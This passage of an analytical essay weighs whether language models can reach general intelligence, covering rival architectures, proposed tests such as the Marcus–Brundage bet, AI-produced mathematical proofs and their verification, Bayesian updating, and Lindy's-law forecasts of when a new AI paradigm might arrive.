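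Generative models may offer a similar shortcut. Odyssey claims that its Odyssey-3 model learned to control several robot arms from a few dozen hours of demonstrations, Inc. Russia reports. The company also says the arms recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations contained none. A controller trained on about two hours of play in the game GTA V also worked in Red Dead Redemption 2. Odyssey-3 generates video, so if these claims hold up, learning from a few hours of practice does not require JEPA. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces another rival to JEPA, a transformer that generates images and video from everything it has seen so far. The term "world model" therefore covers both JEPA and the generative methods that LeCun considers a mistake.

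LLM developers are already adopting both ideas, which is the most damaging objection to the in-principle claim. Reinforcement learning is standard in LLM training, and Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience, AlphaProof, began as a language model. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports a claim by the start-up Induction Labs that it trained a world model of a computer terminal on experience a model had gathered by exploring without human supervision. The company also claims that this world model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of simulating terminals.

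The same is happening in robotics. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 robot controller on a model already trained on text and images, and a robot using it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen before. Assran and colleagues connected their own encoder to an LLM and reported the best results for a model of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. If such combinations keep working, JEPA and reinforcement learning may turn out to be components of LLM-based systems.

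### Results that would separate the programmes from LLMs

A test has to isolate what each programme would add. LeCun notes that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, which is a natural standard for his programme, though household work would be safer than driving and easier to repeat. Researchers could take two identical robots, one that plans with a JEPA and one that uses the best available LLM-based controller, and let both learn from the same videos. Each robot would then get 20 hours of practice in one home and be tested on 30 chores in ten unfamiliar homes, without photographs of intermediate steps. If the JEPA robot completed 80% of the chores and the other 40%, and the difference persisted when the LLM-based robot got ten times as much practice, LeCun's design would have supplied an ability that LLMs lack.

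If both robots learned equally fast, predicting embeddings would have no special advantage. LeCun's programme would also fail this test if its robot needed thousands of hours of practice, or still needed people to divide each chore into stages. Success would show only that the robot learns physical skills efficiently. LeCun's ambition extends well beyond robots, so AMI would need separate evidence that the same kind of model can plan a product launch or a scientific study.

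Ineffable Intelligence takes DeepMind's work on Go as a model. In 2017, DeepMind trained one network on human experts' moves and an identical one by self-play from scratch. The first predicted human moves better, but the second beat it within 24 hours of training. A comparable experiment today would have two agents do work that has no simulator or automatic checker, such as running a greenhouse for several seasons. One would start from an LLM and the other without human data, with equal computation and experience. If the agent without human data overtook the other and discovered methods that growers found useful, imitation would have been holding LLMs back. If it never caught up, or succeeded only in games and formal mathematics, human data would look like a useful start.

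OaK's distinctive prediction is that an agent should learn faster over its lifetime. An OaK agent might need ten hours to learn each new task in its first week and one hour in its thirtieth, because it could reuse options it had discovered itself. It would also have to keep its old skills and improve much more than an LLM-based agent with good notes and the same experience. If the agent learned no faster after 30 weeks, or if its designers had to choose the useful features, OaK would not have delivered the open-ended learning that Sutton wants.

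## Which results would force a revision, and of which claim?

A contest between an LLM and a rival design can show which of them learns better, but not whether either is generally intelligent. People who disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent can still agree on tasks that would count as evidence, if they choose the tasks before anyone knows the results. Gary Marcus did this in December 2024 in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

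### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet, Brundage should accept these odds only if he thinks he has more than about a 91% chance of winning. But both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result affects only who picks the charities. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

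The two agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count. Some tailoring is acceptable, since people who write great screenplays have seen films, but they suggest a limit for each task of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted if they think existing AI could do it.

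| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | plausible, but not established under the bet's conditions |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | plausible, but not established under the bet's conditions |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | plausible with a program that checks sources |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | close: strong on small new games, uneven on commercial ones |
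| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | plausible with a program that checks citations |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | large programs are feasible, reliability is in doubt |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books | apparently far off |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | apparently far off |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries | arguable, because of recent mathematics |
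| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check | close, if the translations are faithful |

These positions are estimates, and the judges may disagree. For games, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Guides to both games are widely available online. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because the benchmark's games were new to the model, but they are much simpler than commercial games.

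Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years, provided they need few new ideas and their results are easy to check. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length falls to hours or days. This shorter length matters more for the bet, which requires code that is reliably free of bugs.

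Courts have repeatedly penalised lawyers whose briefs cited cases invented by a chatbot. But those lawyers used cheap tools carelessly, while the bet's budget is large enough to check every citation against a database.

Even if AI passes all seven tasks that don't involve a great book, screenplay or discovery, Brundage still needs one of those three. If AI had an independent 90% chance on each of the seven, it would have only a 48% chance of passing them all. Planned Obsolescence describes AI agents' writing as still poor in August 2026, so a discovery looks like his best chance of the three.

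If Brundage won the bet, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI still falls short of general intelligence, and against any forecast that it would continue to fall short after 2027. The effect on the claim that LLMs cannot get there in principle would depend on how the winning system was designed, because Marcus counts an LLM with enough symbolic tools as a hybrid. The bet also leaves out robotics, and none of its tasks requires a system to keep learning for months, so LeCun, Patel and Byrnes could accept the result and keep their main objections.

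### Ten cognitive abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more systematic test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people perform in different mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the test covers ten of them, each worth up to 10% of the total score.

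| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points GPT-5 lacked may be much harder to gain than the ones it had, so its total doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort. A later model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it would forget what it had learned about a new job at the end of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest part can limit the whole. They also warn that a long context window can hide a lack of lasting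 memory, and a search tool can hide unreliable recall.

Fares Fourati recalculated the scores later in 2025 with averages that give weak abilities more weight, and GPT-5's total fell to about 24%. Neither he nor Hendrycks's group seems to have published a comparable score for a 2026 model. Reasoning and vision have probably improved since GPT-5, but the zero for storing memories is more informative about the in-principle claim because it comes from a feature that deployed LLMs still share.

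### Have language models discovered anything new?

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of Silver and Sutton's view that imitation cannot produce new insights, because nobody has written down the answers and a program such as Lean can check a proposed proof. OpenAI researchers made an early, mistaken claim of success in October 2025, when they announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing solutions that the owner of a website about the problems had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

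Much stronger evidence appeared in 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* gives OpenAI's answer, which is that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution stops being smooth. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took 17.

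On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published results on roughly one in eleven. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic then released separate proofs of Valiant's 1979 conjecture on the same day. The conjecture concerns two similar calculations on a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant can be calculated quickly, and the conjecture implies that the permanent can't. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that theorists have long seen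 it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

The next day, OpenAI claimed to have found that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 2.25. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced the best known value to about 2.37. Many expected the true value to be 2. For n = 10,000, an exponent of 2.25 means about a billion operations instead of the ordinary method's trillion, ignoring constant factors. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the argument that any faster method could also be used to check whether several lists contain repeated entries in fewer operations than mathematicians have proved necessary.

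### How far can these proofs be trusted?

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but people still have to check that the statement means what the paper claims. In the matrix manuscript, the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the written theorem also covers methods that do. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, so the theorem may be true.

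Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error. OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors.

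The evidence for the later proofs also varies. Three independently written programs have checked Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that no full review by mathematicians is on public record. The Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis runs to about 17.4 million lines, according to the Romanian report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*. OpenAI has not published its 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics, so outsiders cannot assess it.

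A correct proof may still owe its main idea to people. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster were using it on the same problem, and accused OpenAI of adopting their method, which OpenAI denies. An earlier OpenAI result, about whether infinite groups can always be approximated by finite ones, built on two recent human papers. Scientific American quotes Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, as nevertheless calling the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped with the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, but that the AI produced the mathematical arguments.

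Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, so this dependence doesn't make the results mere retrieval. The strongest evidence of novelty comes from results that contradict what experts had written. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. He had expected that proving anything higher would be not much easier than settling P versus NP. A model that only repeated the prevailing view would have answered 2. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, also contradicts the prevailing view. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the disproof but do not regard their participation as certification.

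If these systems are next-token predictors with further training, their results refute the claim that such predictors can never go beyond what people have written. Claude probably fits that description. OpenAI has not disclosed how its unreleased model works, so the implications of its results for LLMs are less clear. Reinforcement learning with automatic proof checking may also have supplied what imitation could not, in which case Silver and Sutton would be right about the limits of imitation alone.

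The present-gap claim still largely holds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already written that correct solutions to open mathematical problems are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Mathematics has exact rules and many worked examples, and few other jobs have a checker like Lean. The models had also been trained on almost all the published mathematics they needed, unlike the model in Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra.

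In the Marcus–Brundage bet, the judges may have to decide whether a proof counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery, and how much people contributed to it. Cost could also matter. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI spent some $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, about 15 times the bet's suggested limit. The cheaper October results would fall well within that limit. For translating proofs into Lean, Marcus and Brundage later agreed on a narrower test of 20 papers from different areas, all of which must be translated successfully. A translation that proves the theorem by another route, as seems to have happened with Navier–Stokes, could fail this test.

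### A model that stops at 1911

A test attributed to Hassabis would check for originality on a larger scale. Researchers would train a model only on text written up to 1911 and ask it to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have some help, because by 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need.

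The researchers could check specific numbers. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, while his completed theory gives about 1.75. A model that derived the second figure would have found something absent from its training data. The completed theory also explains why Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers already knew about that discrepancy, so explaining it would be a weaker test.

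Several groups have trained models on old text, though none at the scale this test needs:

- Daniel Göttlich and colleagues, working with the University of Zurich, trained the Ranke-4B models from scratch on 80 billion tokens. One of them uses only text from before the First World War. They built the models to study how people of the time thought, not to make discoveries.
- Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and described the results of later physics experiments to it. It sometimes wrote that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but he considered it too small for meaningful reasoning.
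- Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Given examples of the programming language Python, which appeared in 1991, it could write a few very simple programs, mostly small changes to the examples. It did much worse than a similar model trained on modern text.

Talkie learned something about a subject that did not exist when its training texts were written, but changing an example is far from developing a theory. Its failures are also weak evidence against LLMs, because Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly 60 times as many tokens. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1912 to train a model at that scale.

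A success would be convincing only if the researchers could rule out leaks of later knowledge. Modern text can enter the training data through new introductions to old books and through documents that libraries have misdated. Talkie's developers found that the model contained information about some events after 1930. Researchers can also leak the answer without noticing. If they generate 100,000 theories and a physicist picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has made the hardest judgement. The model would have to choose the best theory before anyone with modern knowledge looked at them.

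### What a claimed breakthrough should have to show

Claims for new architectures need strict tests too. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications to the transformer in one shared setting, and most did not meaningfully improve performance. A claimed breakthrough should therefore meet five conditions.

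A fair comparison between a new design and a transformer would give both the same data and computation. Training a transformer with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A design that sends every token through its layers eight times needs about eight times as much computation as an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, so the transformer should get that extra computation too. Researchers should also spend as much effort tuning the transformer as they spend on their own design.

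**Gains at several sizes.** Yi Tay and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) that the best design at one size may not be the best at another. Suppose a new design needs less computation than a transformer to reach the same score:

| Model size | Shrinking advantage | Constant advantage | Growing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million weights | 4 times less | 2 times less | 2 times less |
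| 1 billion | 2 times less | 2 times less | 4 times less |
| 10 billion | no saving | 2 times less | 8 times less |

A method that halves the compute needed at every model size is useful, but no more useful than buying twice as many chips. A method whose savings grow with model size could change how quickly AI improves. If methods were compared only at 100 million weights, the one whose advantage shrinks as models get larger would look the most impressive.

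The researchers should test the design on problems written after its training ended, preferably by people who do not know how it works. If the claim is about general ability, the problems should come from several fields.

A group with no stake in the result should replicate it by training the system again from the published code. Testing a finished system independently, as ARC Prize did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, is a useful first step.

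The researchers should run an ablation, replacing only the new part with a standard one to see whether the gain disappears. For that model, most of the gain remained.

A design would also be important if it could do something that LLMs cannot do at any affordable price, such as learn a trade over several months, even if it needed more computation than a transformer on ordinary tests. The other four conditions would still apply. Meeting all of them would be evidence that AGI may arrive sooner, but it would not show that LLMs can never reach it.

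### Which observation counts against which claim

In the table, each result has passed the relevant checks, and the timing claim covers the next several years.

| Observation | Present-gap claim | In-principle claim | Timing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM masters another set of puzzles | slightly weaker | almost unchanged | slightly weaker |
| An LLM proves a famous conjecture with little human help | weaker for mathematics, little changed elsewhere | weaker if it rests on a lack of originality | weaker |
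| One system passes eight Marcus–Brundage tasks | much weaker | depends on the system's design | much weaker |
| An LLM with frozen weights learns new jobs for months as fast as people | much weaker | much weaker, as is Byrnes's reason for doubt | much weaker |
| An LLM does the same by updating its weights | much weaker | weaker, but Byrnes's reason for doubt is stronger | much weaker |
| A model trained on text up to 1911 derives general relativity | slightly weaker | much weaker | weaker |
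| A robot with a JEPA learns chores that LLM-based robots cannot | stronger for physical skills | slightly stronger | weaker |
| A new design's advantage over transformers grows with size | unchanged | unchanged | weaker |
| Far more computation brings no progress in lasting learning | stronger | somewhat stronger | stronger |

### A worked update

How much a forecaster should change her probability for a claim depends on how much more likely the result is if the claim is false than if it is true. Suppose she gives the in-principle claim a probability of 0.7. Before seeing the result of the twelve-week test with private software in a newly invented language, she estimates that a frozen LLM has a 0.30 chance of improving as quickly as new programmers if the claim is false, and a 0.05 chance if it is true. The second figure isn't zero because a system could pass this test and still never reach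 AGI.

Suppose the LLM passes. By Bayes' theorem,

P(claim | pass) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.035 / 0.125 = 0.28

A result six times likelier if the claim is false has reduced her confidence from 70% to 28%. If the LLM fails,

P(claim | fail) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70) = 0.665 / 0.875 = 0.76

Failure moves her much less, because she expected it in either case.

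She shouldn't apply the same factor again if the same model passes a second, similar test. Doing so would take her probability to about 6%, but a model that has passed once will probably pass again whether or not the claim is true. For the same reason, several hundred proofs from one unreleased model are much weaker evidence than several hundred independent discoveries. The timing claim also needs a separate calculation with its own probabilities.

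### When a critic blames an added component

A critic can avoid this update by saying that the successful system was not really an LLM. Any test of the in-principle claim also assumes that the system is the kind the claim covers. If the system reaches AGI, at least one of the two must be false, the claim or the assumption, and logic alone doesn't settle which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who pointed out that experiments test groups of assumptions together.

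The critic's earlier commitments can settle it. Suppose a system reaches AGI, and the critic had given the in-principle claim a probability of 0.7. Before the result, he was 90% sure that the claim covered this system. The probability that the claim was true but did not cover the system was then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The claim was false with probability 0.30. If success was equally likely in those two cases, his confidence in the claim should fall to

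0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30) ≈ 0.19

Suppose he waits for the result and then says there was only a 20% chance that the claim covered the system. The same calculation gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.30) ≈ 0.65, so the result barely changes his confidence in the claim, though it should have changed his mind.

Naming the criteria in advance prevents this. A useful prediction would specify the network, whether its weights may change, which tools it may use, the task, the budget and the date. For example, a critic might predict that no transformer with frozen weights will pass the twelve-week test before 2030, whatever notes and tools it has. If one did pass, the critic could still say that passing the test is not AGI, but not that the notes and tools disqualified the transformer. Bakshi partly does this by making five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it.

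A critic who credits a system's success to a particular component, such as a symbolic planner, should say in advance that he will accept the result of an ablation. If the system succeeds just as often without the planner, he should count the success against his claim.

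## How soon could a new design appear and overtake language models?

Even if LLMs cannot reach AGI, a critic still has to estimate how long a better design will take, because the timing claim covers that design too. Researchers would have to invent the design, show that it works at large scale, and then develop it into AGI. The transformer has been through the first two steps, so its history gives some idea of how long they can take.

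### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. They built on another group's 2014 work adding attention to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips. OpenAI followed with GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 used about 14,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the 2017 paper. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost five and a half years after the transformer.

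In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this delay would not recur, because most of it was spent scaling up and "we've already scaled up". The arithmetic supports his argument, since a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could repeat GPT-3's training in a little over two hours. A company with such a cluster could test a new design at that scale in an afternoon, if the design ran well on its chips.

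Other causes of delay could recur. Developers had to learn how to scale transformers. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional computation on larger networks, and developers followed this mistaken rule until DeepMind showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow equally fast. A new design would need its own scaling rules, efficient software and perhaps its own data. If it learned from the consequences of actions, developers would need records of those actions, which a large cluster would not supply. One to three years from invention to proof at scale therefore seems more plausible than five years or a few months.

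We can't tell from history how long it takes to get from a design that works at scale to AGI. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that transformers worked at scale, and six years later people still disagree about whether any transformer is an AGI.

### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. It takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians met. Alexander applies it to paradigms, or basic approaches to building AI. If the current paradigm has age a, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one is

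P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 9/18, or 50%, chance that a successor will take more than nine more years to arrive. The chance that it will take more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. There is also a 25% chance that it will take more than 27 years.

Alexander disputes the inference that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be too far away to worry about. He argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Many believers in LLMs expect AGI about that soon. If the missing advance is as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

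The answer depends heavily on which event is counted. Alexander also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and test-time reasoning, which uses a chain of thought.

| Last advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
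| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Learning from human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Test-time reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Which row a forecaster should use depends on what the critic thinks must be replaced. Test-time reasoning greatly improved LLMs without replacing them, so another advance of that size might arrive soon and still not satisfy any critic. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs, so the transformer's row fits his view best. Someone who thinks deep learning itself is a mistake should use one of the top two rows. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same problem about any use of the law, since the user must first define the thing whose age counts.

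### What the calculation assumes

Lindy's law may look like numerology, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives it from simple assumptions. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance k of arriving in every short period, nobody knows k, and all values between 0 and some maximum K are equally likely. The chance of no breakthrough in the first t years, averaged over all these values, is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

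When Kt is large, the top of the fraction is close to 1. Dividing S(a + t) by S(a) then gives a/(a + t), which is Alexander's formula. The expected wait grows because every year without a breakthrough is evidence that k is small, even though k never changes. Laplace's rule of succession, from the early nineteenth century, gives nearly the same answer. After n years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). For the transformer's nine years, this is 9%, compared with 10% from Alexander's formula.

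The chance of a breakthrough has probably not stayed constant, because AI research has grown enormously. Ord shows that if the chance rises as a power of time, a version of the law survives with shorter waits. If it rises in proportion to the time since 2017, for example, the formula becomes

P(wait > t) = (a / (a + t))²

and the median wait falls from nine years to 3.7. If the chance grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears. With a chance that doubles every three years, the median would be about 2.7 years. Ideas may also become harder to find. Alexander thinks that in most fields this roughly cancels the growth in researchers, but that AI has grown so fast that Lindy's law overestimates the wait.

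The formula also ignores everything before 2017. If deep learning and the transformer are the only advances of the required size since 1967, there have been two successes in 59 years. With the same starting assumption about k, the chance of waiting more than t years is then (59/(59 + t))³, and the median wait is about 15 years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the field had a tiny fraction of today's researchers and computing power in the 1970s, but it shows how much the result depends on counting from the latest success.

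A new paradigm might not lead to AGI. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance of AGI within ten years and assumes it takes five years to get from invention to AGI. The next advance as large as the transformer must then arrive within five years, which has a 36% chance. If she gives it a one-in-three chance of being the advance that AGI requires, the result is 12%. Cutting the delay from five years to two raises this only to 16%. Her estimate therefore depends more on whether the next paradigm is the right one than on how quickly companies can scale it.

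### Why attention has been hard to replace

The many failed attempts to replace attention are a reason to expect a longer wait. Attention requires a lot of compute for long texts, so researchers have proposed dozens of more efficient substitutes since 2017. Several are used alongside attention in hybrid models, but none has replaced it in the leading models.

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a large model that replaced full attention in seven of every eight layers with a form that needs less computation. That October it returned to full attention for its M2 model. Its engineers said the replacement had looked just as good in small tests, but larger models using it did worse on reasoning with many steps.

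Engineers also keep improving the transformer. FlashAttention, published in 2022, computes exactly the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data around the chip, and in its inventors' tests GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast. A rival whose only advantage was being three times as fast would have lost that advantage, even though the transformer's design had not changed. Transformers also suit today's chips, because they spend most of their time multiplying large matrices in parallel, which is what Nvidia's chips do best. A network that needed many small steps in sequence would leave most of such a chip idle.

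TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the transformer's position to its record of improving fairly smoothly as developers add data and computation. A company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run can predict the result much better for a transformer than for an untested design, which gives investors another reason for caution. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, a play-money prediction market, one trader backed transformers because he doubted that companies would pay for such a large run on a new architecture.

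Alexander accepts that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects progress to resume after a few months of confusion while companies tried their existing proposals. That is plausible if one of those proposals works. The substitutes for attention are poor evidence that one will, because most of their inventors wanted to make transformers more efficient, not to give them an ability they lacked. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more hopeful. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling students that he would bet on another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", the recurrent networks that led the field before 2017.

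### The Rush–Frankle bet

In a bet between Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Otherwise, Rush wins. The short definition does not settle some hard cases. According to a trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Rush would count a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many subnetworks for each token, as Transformer-like if those subnetworks are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids like Jamba.

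Forecasters have given very different odds on the same proposition. On Manifold, the chance that Frankle is right rose from 56% in August 2025 to 64% in April 2026. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters gave him a 98% chance in November 2025. The proposition's vague definition may explain part of the difference, and traders on Manifold, which uses play money, have little reason to correct a price when the payout is months away. One trader gave up his bet against transformers because he expected researchers to look for better reinforcement learning instead of new architectures.

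By December 2026, no developer of a leading model seems to have announced abandoning attention, so Frankle looks likely to win. The result could be hard to verify because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full designs.

A win for Frankle would be evidence that companies replace networks slowly, but we would learn little from it about other changes to a design. For example, if a developer found a way for a transformer to keep learning for years, Frankle would still win, even though LLMs would have gained the ability that Byrnes thinks they lack.

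### How much past progress came from new designs

Estimates of algorithmic progress seem to show that better designs appear steadily. They measure how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to predict text equally well had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, including changes to its activation functions, encoding of word order and training algorithm. Most of these improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, they reduced it by a factor of about eight, compared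 with almost 22 if the separate gains are multiplied.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about eight times less computation than the LSTM. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times less. Extending these trends gives an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 and 352 times at the scale of 2023. Their reconstruction of all progress up to 2023 is then

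352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 comes from the transformer, 3.7 from correcting the mistaken scaling rule, and 2.6 from everything else they counted. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total.

The extrapolation is long, since training runs in 2023 used about 100,000 times as much computation as these experiments. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The estimate for "everything else" may be too low, because Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which mixture-of-experts models reduced the computation needed at large scale by a factor of 7 or 20, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed a factor of 2. But correcting this would strengthen their main point that a design's value can depend heavily on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly finds that the most useful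 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale.

Rapid measured progress is not evidence that new paradigms arrive often if most of the gain came from one invention that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary transformer.

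Other estimates differ mainly in what they include. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the cost of training about fourfold each year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that such figures include better use of hardware and better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3.

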